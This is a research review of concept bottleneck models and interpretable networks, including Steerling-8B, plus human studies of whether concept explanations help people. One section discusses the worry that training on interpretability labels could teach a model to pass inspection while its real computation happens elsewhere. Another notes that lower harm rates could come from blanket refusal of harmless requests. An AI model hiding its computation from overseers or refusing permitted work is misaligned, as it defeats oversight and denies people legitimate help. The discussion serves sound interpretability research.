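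This works only if the columns are the properties that people want to reason about. A hospital record may have hundreds of measurements, and a doctor may prefer an explanation in terms of a condition that shows up in several of them. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a method for finding such concepts and tests it on electronic health records. Because the data may not determine a unique set of concepts, the method proposes several sets that all predict the outcome, and an expert chooses the one that makes the most sense. Without concept labels, it found four of five concepts that the researchers had defined in advance.

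### Time series

A recording of brain activity has no obvious parts. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, this creates a circular problem, because defining a pattern requires knowing where it starts and ends, and finding those boundaries requires knowing which patterns to look for. Earlier methods often cut the signal into pieces of equal length or used a list of patterns that experts had defined.

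Their method, ConceptTime, starts with a forecaster that learns from unlabelled recordings to predict the next measurement. The forecast is a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², so it includes how uncertain the prediction is. When the actual measurement x arrives, the method computes a value called surprise:

surprise = ½ × [log σ² + (x − μ)² / σ²]

For recordings with several channels, it averages this value over the channels. The same error produces a much larger surprise with a smaller σ, meaning a more confident forecast. If the forecast is 0 and the measurement is 0.5, the surprise is 10.2 with σ = 0.1 but only about 0.1 with σ = 1.

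ConceptTime divides the recording at points that maximize total surprise, while keeping each segment 8 to 40 steps long. It describes each segment by statistics such as the average forecast, the shape of the forecasting errors and the moment of greatest surprise. A clustering method groups similar segments from the training recordings into 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Only the last part, a small network that predicts the class from the sequence of concepts, is trained on task labels.

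Abeywickrama and colleagues tested ConceptTime on 17 datasets and report that it was more accurate than the other interpretable methods and competitive with ordinary networks. On a dataset of brain recordings, it distinguished seizures from other activity with nearly 98% accuracy using 1% of the labels. InceptionTime, an ordinary network for time series, reached 95.1% with the same share of labels. On data from wearable sensors, a version that described segments by the forecaster's averages and variances identified 87.7% of activities, while a version that used the shape of the raw signal identified 42.7%.

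This is strong evidence that suitable self-supervision exists outside images, but weaker evidence that it produces concepts in the full sense. A cluster might contain segments in which the signal suddenly departed from a confident forecast. That pattern is consistent, but a neurologist may not have a word for it. Someone still has to name it from examples, with the same risk of error as for unlabelled image concepts.

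Abeywickrama and colleagues also say that their concepts cannot leak label information, because the stages that form them use no task labels. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in image models whose concept encoder was trained without task labels. Like those models, ConceptTime uses graded concept values, but until a concept has a name, no one can judge whether its values carry more information than the name describes.

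### Molecules

Molecules have the opposite problem, with plenty of exact labels but too many candidate concepts. *GlassMol* (Rivera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the chemistry program RDKit to calculate 200 properties of each molecule from its structure, such as LogP, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. Given a description of the task, such as predicting liver damage from a drug, GPT-4 then selects the most relevant properties, 40 of them in the main experiments.

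The rest is a jointly trained concept bottleneck model with a linear task predictor. Rivera and colleagues tried two backbones, a language model that takes the molecule as a line of text and a graph network that takes its atoms and bonds. They tested both on 13 datasets about how the body handles drugs and whether they are toxic. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

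| Backbone | Average without concepts | Average with concepts | Datasets where concepts helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.732 | 0.789 | 13 of 13 |
| Graph network | 0.766 | 0.778 | 9 of 13, with one tie |

With the graph network, concepts did worst on a test for a type of heart toxicity, where the score fell from 0.790 to 0.695.

These comparisons leave out a linear model that uses the exact property values. RDKit can calculate the same 40 properties for any new molecule, so such a model would not need a neural network to estimate them. Beating networks without a concept layer does not show that the estimates are better than the exact values. If the estimates were more useful, leakage from joint training would be one possible reason.

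Concepts can also guide the design of molecules. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) places a concept layer inside a network that generates molecular graphs. In one example, changing a concept value makes the network generate a molecule that includes a ring of four atoms.

### Three readings of the restriction

The claim that these networks are limited to images could mean that they cannot in principle handle other inputs, that other inputs lack labels, or that few researchers have tried using other inputs.

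The examples above rule out the first reading, because they show that networks can learn to predict through concepts from text, tables, time series and molecules, often with little or no loss of accuracy. The main theoretical obstacle to learning concepts without labels, the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, applies to images as much as to other data.

The shortage of concept labels is a bigger problem for some inputs than for others. Tables with meaningful columns need no concept labels, and for molecules, software can calculate many of the labels more cheaply than people can label photographs. Few text datasets have human concept labels. Embedding models can supply labels instead, though these are less reliable. The shortage is most serious for time series. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe concept annotation for such data as rare and expensive, and their method avoids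 it by leaving the concepts unnamed during training.

The third reading has the most support. Poeta and colleagues describe graphs and data that change over time as underexplored, and most of the newer methods reuse ideas from image models. Sun and colleagues replaced CLIP with a text-embedding model, ECO-Concept borrowed its first losses from image networks, and GlassMol uses ordinary joint training with calculated labels. ConceptTime is the main exception, since it needed a new way to decide where a concept begins and ends. The small changes in the other methods suggest that neglect explains more of the gap than any special difficulty. The low count alone would not show this, because researchers could have tried other inputs and failed.

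Premise 3 was therefore a fair description of most research up to 2023, but it does not describe a fixed limit. It is still most accurate for time series whose concepts must have names that experts already use.

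## A language model trained on machine-made concept labels

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. It writes text on any subject, whereas the text networks described so far have a few hundred concepts at most and mostly do a single task. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. That also makes it the largest test of whether self-explaining networks can work beyond images.

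Madsen and colleagues built the model at Guide Labs and describe it in a long technical report. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from the company, which also has a product to sell. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform that runs on Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs offers this platform by invitation as a research preview.

### Labelling 11 billion passages

Nobody could label a language model's training text by hand, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages.

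In the first stage, Madsen and colleagues sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million chunks. A typical chunk of web text has about 150 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model from the company Mistral then tagged each chunk's topic, purpose, tone and minor details. For example, it gave a passage about finding rare creatures in a Pokémon game the tags "video-games", "how-to" and "random-generation". The model wrote about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

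The second stage turned tags into concepts. The researchers converted each tag into a vector and grouped nearby vectors into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" were together. The Mistral model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 low-rated clusters. The same model gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. After merging near-duplicates and adding short fixed lists for tone, demographic references and alignment, the researchers had 33,732 concepts. About 38% of them concern science and 8% medicine.

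In the third stage, the researchers trained a smaller model, the annotator, to predict a chunk's concepts from its text. They then ran it on the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

To check the labels, the same Mistral model that wrote the tags and named the clusters rated how strongly each label applied to its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts derived from them and 2.94 for the annotator's predictions. A 3 means "moderately present", so the typical label that Steerling-8B learned from names something present in the text but not its main subject. Because the model was rating labels based on its own work, it may have missed its own errors. People gave ratings about 0.4 points higher, but they checked only small samples, such as 50 chunks for the tags.

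### Missing labels

Atlas lists the concepts a chunk contains but never those it lacks. The Mistral model might tag a passage about sparrows "birdsong" and leave out "plumage", even though the passage mentions both. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as unknown when they train the annotator. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) state the same principle for the language model in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calling an unlabelled concept "unknown" rather than "negative".

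The loss function that both reports give for the language model does not follow this principle. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens that have been replaced with blanks. At each blank, it computes a value between 0 and 1 for every concept. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the method combines the values k₁, k₂, … at a chunk's blanks into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

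chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

The concept loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and a label of 1 or 0, and a missing label counts as 0. If the model gives "plumage" a probability of 0.9 for the sparrow passage, the loss for that concept is 0.1 if the passage has that label and 2.3 if it doesn't. The loss therefore trains the model to give low probabilities to concepts the annotator missed.

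The formula also does not specify where in the chunk a concept occurs. A value of 0.03 at each of 100 blanks gives a chunk probability of 95%, even though no single token clearly expresses the concept.

Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, but a model that ignored the text could achieve about the same loss because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. In the test data, the annotator assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. Giving every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would therefore produce a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) provides better evidence, reporting an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. AUC is the ranking score used to test GlassMol, and guessing would give 50%.

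### The concept module

An ordinary language model computes a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the hidden state. It then multiplies the hidden state by a set of weights for each token in its vocabulary, which gives that token's score. Steerling-8B has a concept module between these two steps. The module splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

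Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a vector, which the module multiplies by the concept's value. The module does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual is what is left over.

Suppose that the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 2), and that the weights for the token "striped" are (1, 1). The score is then 3 + 2 = 5. With two known concepts and one unknown concept, it might break down like this:

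| Part | Value × vector | Contribution to "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: "birds" | 0.9 × (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.9) | 2.7 |
| Known: "weather" | 0.1 × (1, −2) = (0.1, −0.2) | −0.1 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1.0) | 1.5 |
| Residual | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 5.0 |

If a user sets "birds" to 0 and leaves the other parts alone, the score falls by 2.7, exactly as the table predicts.

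However, the total is exact only because the residual makes up any difference. If the module had wrongly given "birds" a value of 0.1, that concept would contribute 0.3, the residual would contribute 3.3, and the total would still be 5.0. Even a module that had learned nothing would produce an exact sum, so the explanation is informative only if the residual is small and each concept matches its name.

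Several parts of the training are meant to ensure this. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what the correctly labelled known concepts leave over. An independence loss penalises only linear correlation between the known and unknown parts. Training also switches off parts of the residual at random so the model cannot rely on it. To limit leakage, the method often replaces the predicted values of known concepts with the labels, a technique called teacher forcing.

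### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
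- **Interpretation:** each concept's description accurately says what its variable encodes.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the unexplained remainder is reported.

The first three concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A leaky concept, such as a "sports" variable that also encodes gender, can meet the first three and still fail the fourth.

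### Whether the concepts affect the output

Steerling-8B formally meets the nativeness condition, because the concept vectors are terms in the sum that produces every score. But in ordinary use the three parts add up to the original hidden state, so bypassing the module would not change the output.

The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. They reported accuracy close to that of ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues later compared versions with and without a residual at a smaller scale and found that the version without one was much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it scored about 31%, compared with about 36% for the version with a residual and 25% for guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual.

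Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the finished model relies on its concepts. Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model and reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the known and unknown concepts together provide most of the information the model needs, but it does not show how much each contributes.

Agreement is exact for the kind of edit in the table, which changes a concept value just before the scores are computed and holds the residual fixed. The steering method that Madsen and colleagues use instead adds a concept's vector to the hidden state in several earlier layers, and a simple sum cannot predict the effect on later layers.

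Validity is easiest to meet for the input. One can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by replacing it with a blank, and Steerling-8B's training included blanks throughout. An ordinary language model's training did not, so its response to a blank might reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the missing word. But the method Madsen and colleagues apply gradually moves each word's vector from the blank to the real word, and Steerling-8B was trained only on the two endpoints.

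The model failed this condition for concepts at first. Madsen and colleagues steered it towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
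| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering after pretraining made the text noticeably worse. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered, a problem they associate with less common concepts. They concluded that the model's training had not included such interventions, so they added short training phases in which they injected a concept's vector at tokens that express it. One loss rewarded the model for activating the concept there, and another for producing words typical of it. Steering improved, but its combined score only matched that of a simple prompt.

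Suppressing concepts can also change the model's behaviour. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that changing concept values reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than finetuning another model on 10,000 corrective examples. One of the two techniques copies in all the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that". This shows that the values control the output, but the technique would work just as well if every concept had the wrong name. The share of harmful answers would also fall if the model became more likely to refuse all requests, including harmless ones.

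*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also tested Steerling-8B by replacing its concept values. The study included an ordinary language model too, and concludes that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". However, it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, so its edits may not have suited Steerling-8B well.

### Whether the names fit

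A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster of tags that have little in common. Madsen and colleagues tested for this in a two-phase study with human participants.

For each concept, they listed the words that are most overrepresented in chunks with that label. The measure is called lift:

lift = share of the word in chunks with the concept / share of the word in all chunks

If "plumage" makes up one word in 1,000 in chunks labelled "birds" and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100.

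In the first phase, nine people saw the word lists for 100 concepts, without the Atlas names. They suggested a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Across 303 responses, they rated the words recognisable (4 or 5) in 55% of cases, borderline in 27% and incoherent (1 or 2) in 17%. They sometimes disagreed, which is unsurprising for short word lists from technical fields.

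In the second phase, eight people rated how well several names fitted the same word lists, for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where each name came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better than names written by people, and both did much better than the names of related concepts. This is fairly strong evidence that the language model did not invent names at random. But the model had an advantage because it had 50 to 100 of each cluster's tags to work from, while the participants had only the word list.

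The study concerns the labels, not Steerling-8B's own variables. Even if the names fit the labelled text perfectly, the model's variable for "birds" could encode something else. To check the variables, Madsen and colleagues list the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most, and a language model rates how well those tokens match the concept's name on a scale from 1 to 5. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* makes the same idea a game in which readers match names such as "SQL Query Keywords" to groups of tokens.

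The average rating was 3.77, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. The match is informative because no loss in the main training rewards it directly. But it only shows which words a concept promotes, not whether the concept becomes active for the right reasons or whether its value carries extra information.

### How much the concepts cover

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score, ignoring whether each is positive or negative:

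coverage = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the "striped" example, the known concepts contribute 2.6 in total, the unknown concept 1.5 and the residual 0.9, so coverage is 4.1/5.0, or 82%. For Steerling-8B, average coverage was 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual.

The 87.6% coverage figure combines known and unknown concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not give separate shares for them. Only the known concepts have names that training tied to labels. For each prediction, the final model uses up to 32 known concepts and up to 128 unknown ones. If the unknown concepts accounted for most of the coverage, most of the explanation would consist of unnamed concepts.

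Large contributions can also cancel out. If the known concepts contribute 10, the unknown concepts −9 and the residual 1, coverage is 95%, but the score is only 2, and half of it comes from the residual.

By their own definition, Steerling-8B meets the coverage condition for any threshold up to 87.6%. A coverage figure for the named concepts alone would be more useful.

### Results at larger scales

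Critics of built-in explanations often expect their cost to grow with the size of the model. Madsen and colleagues tested this by training many small models of four kinds: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without a concept module. For each kind, they estimated how the lowest achievable prediction loss falls as the computing budget C grows:

loss = a × C^(−b)

A larger b means faster improvement. With the concept module, b rose from 0.060 to 0.070 for the next-token models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for the diffusion models. The module takes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B, so it puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size. The rise in b therefore does not mean that concepts help large models learn. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow.

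They then used the small diffusion models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. Its actual loss was 2.72, which is slightly worse but reasonably close, given that Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest computing budget planned for the small models. They don't report a comparison with an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without concepts, which would directly measure how much the concepts raise the loss.

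Their measures of interpretability also improved with more computing. The known and unknown parts became less correlated, the concepts covered more of each prediction, and the concepts' names better matched the tokens they promoted. Larger models mainly improved the separation between known and unknown concepts, while more training text mainly improved the match between names and tokens. Steerling-8B scored slightly lower than predicted from the small models on coverage (87.6% instead of 91.5%) and on how well names matched tokens (3.77 instead of 3.87).

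The improvement was uneven within a single training run. The independence loss, which is higher when the known and unknown parts overlap more, rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. Further training reduced it from 1.9 to 1.5, but training the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.9. Clarity uses the instruction-following version.

### The cost in accuracy

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The first column of the table gives the average over seven benchmarks, which test general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The second gives the average over six benchmarks after instruction training.

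| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The other base models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about six percentage points behind, or roughly 10% in relative terms. The gap is wider for the instruction versions, where the others average 45.4%. The other models all used two to 16 times as much computing as Steerling-8B and trained on different data, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. They are also old by the standards of late 2026, so Steerling-8B is far from the strongest current models.

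Even so, a network with usable general ability learned tens of thousands of named concepts from text, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3. The result is more consistent with premise 2, because the names still come from annotation and the unknown concepts from a form of self-supervision. Atlas also depends on a language model that can already read a passage and describe its contents. To do the same with a recording of brain activity, someone would first need a model that could reliably name its patterns.

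### The objection to training on explanations

The most basic criticism of Steerling-8B is that its training rewards the model for matching concept labels at all. In *simulus shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, simulus calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of a tool that people use to inspect it. The risk is that the model learns to produce the right output on the tool while its real computation happens elsewhere. simulus worries that Steerling-8B's concepts could look right without having a causal effect on the model's decisions.

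Guide Labs answers that the model's design forces predictions to depend on the concepts. A user of the forum Hacker News, adebayoj, who posted the release there and calls Steerling-8B "our model", says that both the architecture and the loss function impose this constraint. Guide Labs adds that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to each token and that removing the residual does little harm. The company argues that if predictions flow through the concepts, editing the concepts changes what the model does "rather than nudging a side channel".

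The argument from architecture is weak because the residual guarantees an exact sum whatever the concepts have learned. The experiments that remove the residual or steer the model are better evidence. Both suggest that the concept module has real causal effects, so the strongest version of the worry, that it has none, is probably wrong.

But the worry also applies to meaning, and one of the company's own experiments supports the critics. It found that training a layer to match labels was not enough to make its vectors fit their names. Madsen and colleagues trained two small models with the same concept loss. In one, they kept replacing half of the predicted concept values with the correct labels. In the other, they gradually stopped doing so. The two models predicted text about equally well, but the rating for how well the names matched the promoted tokens reached about 3.7 in the first and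 stayed near 2.6 in the second.

The comparison with a forbidden technique is also inexact. The Atlas labels describe a text's subject and tone, and the loss does not penalise the model for activating a particular concept while doing something undesirable. It therefore puts less pressure on the model to hide anything than a penalty on suspicious concepts would. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could use rewards based on which concepts a model uses to reach a decision, which would bring the method much closer to what simulus fears.

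Some of the company's public statements also go further than its technical report. Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages that resemble its output, and adebayoj describes this as finding the training data that "caused" the output. Madsen and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. Their method searches for similar passages but doesn't test whether the model would have written something else had it not been trained on them.

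## Whether these explanations help people

Researchers usually test whether a concept is "human-understandable" by checking whether people can name it or match a name to it, as in the study of Steerling-8B's concept names. But someone who understands every concept may still make no better use of the model's answers. To find out whether the concepts help, researchers have to give people a task and compare those who see the concepts with those who see only the answer.

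### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two such experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or as phishing, which tries to trick the recipient into doing something harmful, such as giving away personal information. In the other, 342 people classified birds as Savannah sparrows or Le Conte's sparrows. The researchers expected participants to find the emails familiar but their concepts open to interpretation, and the birds unfamiliar but their concepts clear.

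Each task had its own concept bottleneck model with six concepts, three typical of each answer. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants had one of four levels of support. Some had no help, some saw only the model's answer, and some saw the answer and which of the six concepts the model had detected. The last group could switch any concept on or off and see whether the answer changed.

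Every participant classified ten items without being told whether they were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was correct on eight of them.

| Support | Emails: correct answers | Birds: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three supported groups did significantly better than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. For birds, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, and neither was significantly better than the label-only group. The scores for the two tasks are so similar that these different patterns of significance are weak evidence of a real difference between the tasks. In both tasks, people with concepts did slightly better than the 80% they would have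 scored by always copying the model.

Concepts had the clearest benefit over labels on emails that the model misclassified. People who saw fixed concepts were right about 68% of these emails, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. With birds, concepts seemed to help more when the model was right. People's accuracy on those photographs was 74% without help, 85% with the label, and 89% to 90% with concepts, but the difference between the label and concepts was not significant.

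Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks. About two-thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive. If so, the study would underestimate the benefit of support.

### Who edits the concepts

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (36% for emails and 35% for birds). The others mostly edited concepts that the model had wrong. In the bird study, participants changed 33% of these concepts and 5% of those the model had right. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%. Even so, participants left most of the model's concept errors uncorrected.

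When people edited at least one concept for a bird, they classified it correctly 88% of the time, compared with 79% when they edited none. For emails, editing made no significant difference.

Leaving out the people who never edited raised the bird group's accuracy from 83% to 86%. The difference from the label-only group's 79% was barely significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). However, people who choose to edit may simply be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion did not produce a similar gain for emails.

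That reply is only partly convincing, because motivation may matter more when the task is unfamiliar. The exclusion also removed less engaged people from one group but not from the label-only group, where nobody could identify them. The comparison is therefore no longer between randomly assigned groups.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more likely to help when people are unsure of the right answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to identify, and when people interact with the model. The first two conditions are hard to separate in these experiments, because the bird task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts.

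Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the supported groups. But participants who edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. This may be reasonable, since the model was wrong about one item in five.

### Doctors and card players

Koh and colleagues showed that corrections improve a model's predictions, but they used a simulated expert who always knew the correct concept value. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested corrections by real people. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. Seven participants edited concepts, making 93 changes, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. The edits generally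 made the concept values more accurate, but not the diagnoses.

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model that suggested moves. With an accurate model, players chose the best move 84.6% of the time without explanations and 91.0% of the time with concepts. With a deliberately weakened model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The overall gain from concepts was statistically significant, but only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction and is easier to pass. Players who edited concepts were not significantly more accurate than the others. Each group had only 13 players. Bogani and colleagues also note that the sliders for editing concepts allowed intermediate values for concepts that could only be true or false, which may have confused people.

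A larger medical study found that explanations increased confidence more than accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested 116 clinicians on telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The model diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two warning signs, which it had learned from dermatologists' labels. The clinicians' average accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis, and 73.2% when they also saw the warning signs. The gain from adding the signs was not statistically significant, but it came with a rise of about 12% in the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and about 18% in their trust in the model. If confidence rises without accuracy, people may be less likely to question a wrong answer.

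A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It showed 76 dermatologists only the sign that the model was most confident about. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a significant gain. The researchers suggest that the earlier study may have confused people by showing every detected sign, including doubtful ones. But the dermatologists always saw the images with the diagnosis alone first and with the explanation later, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice.

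The follow-up model predicts the diagnosis and the signs through separate outputs, so the signs do not produce the diagnosis. This makes it an attached design, like the network of Sarkar and colleagues. An explanation may help a doctor without being the model's actual reason, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes a similar study of explanations based on prototypes. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly reduce their error further, and some did worse.

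### Predicting a self-driving car

Explanations can also help people anticipate what a machine will do. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional tested this with CW-Net, which displays concepts such as "close to cyclist" while a car is driving. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

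Kenny and colleagues added these concepts after the car's planner, the network that chooses its path, had already been trained. They left the planner unchanged and trained a new module to predict the concepts from its internal representation. This took 130 million scenes with concept labels, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The last step of the combined system, CW-Net, uses the concepts to choose a path, and the researchers trained the system to imitate the original planner. Like the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, CW-Net is a new concept-based model built on top of an existing network.

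*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a case from the road tests in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

In the other case, the car stopped for a cyclist as expected, but the display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. The safety driver noticed this and became more cautious around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that a separate safety system, not the planner, had been applying the brakes, so the caution was justified.

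These cases illustrate how explanations can help, but not how often they do. MIT News reports that explanations also significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour in larger online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas, but does not give the size of the improvement.

Tomov, a co-author of the study who works at Motional, says CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%. The tests used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so there were more mistakes for the explanations to reveal.

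### How many concepts people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because of an earlier experiment in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). In it, 125 online workers looked at photographs of scenes. Most of them marked which concepts from a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. Their marks produced a score for each of four possible scenes, such as "bedroom", and the highest-scoring scene served as a prediction of the model's answer. Another group saw example images for each scene instead of concepts.

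| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and made people miss more concepts, without improving their predictions. Even the shortest list was only slightly better than example images. 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64.

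Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. That limit is based mainly on people's stated preferences, and the measurements better support a limit of about eight. However, participants had to check every concept, which someone reading an explanation might not do. Many models exceed both limits. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 concepts, and Steerling-8B can use up to 32 named concepts, plus many unnamed ones, for a single prediction.

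Even a short explanation can give people too much information. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used simple predictive models rather than concept networks. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when it was right, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that information overload made the mistakes harder to notice.

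### Choosing which concepts to annotate

These results are a reason to check whether people agree about a concept before paying for thousands of labels. Two of the researchers working with Bogani independently labelled the images and emails in their experiments, and agreed on 90% of the bird labels but only 74% of the email labels. A similar check needs only a few dozen examples and could show that a concept such as "operational tone" needs a clearer definition or should be dropped.

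Labels for individual images also matter more when people will see the concepts. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, because CUB's species-level labels can mark a bird's chest as striped even when it is hidden. Even under these favourable conditions, an exploratory analysis suggested that errors in concepts people could not edit led them to reject correct answers. Letting people edit the concepts seemed to prevent this. The effect was small, and no photograph had more than two concept errors.

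Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain. They trained simple classifiers to detect CUB's concepts and compared them with classifiers for the species. The median precision score, adjusted for how common each label is, was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. If a species is easier to recognise than its striped chest, a network can do well by recognising the species first and inferring the stripes, as Saralajew and colleagues found.

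Short lists also reduce the work of annotation. The sparrow model's concept encoder learned from 28,470 labels, six for each of 4,745 photographs, whereas labelling all 112 concepts in the same photographs would take about 531,000. Language models produced the concept labels for the emails, guided by expert labels for some of the messages.

But a list of concepts short enough for people to follow may be too short for the task. Six concepts can separate two sparrow species, but telling 200 species apart requires many more, and missing concepts make leakage more likely. One solution is to annotate a larger set and train the task predictor to use only a few concepts for each class, as Srivastava and colleagues did.
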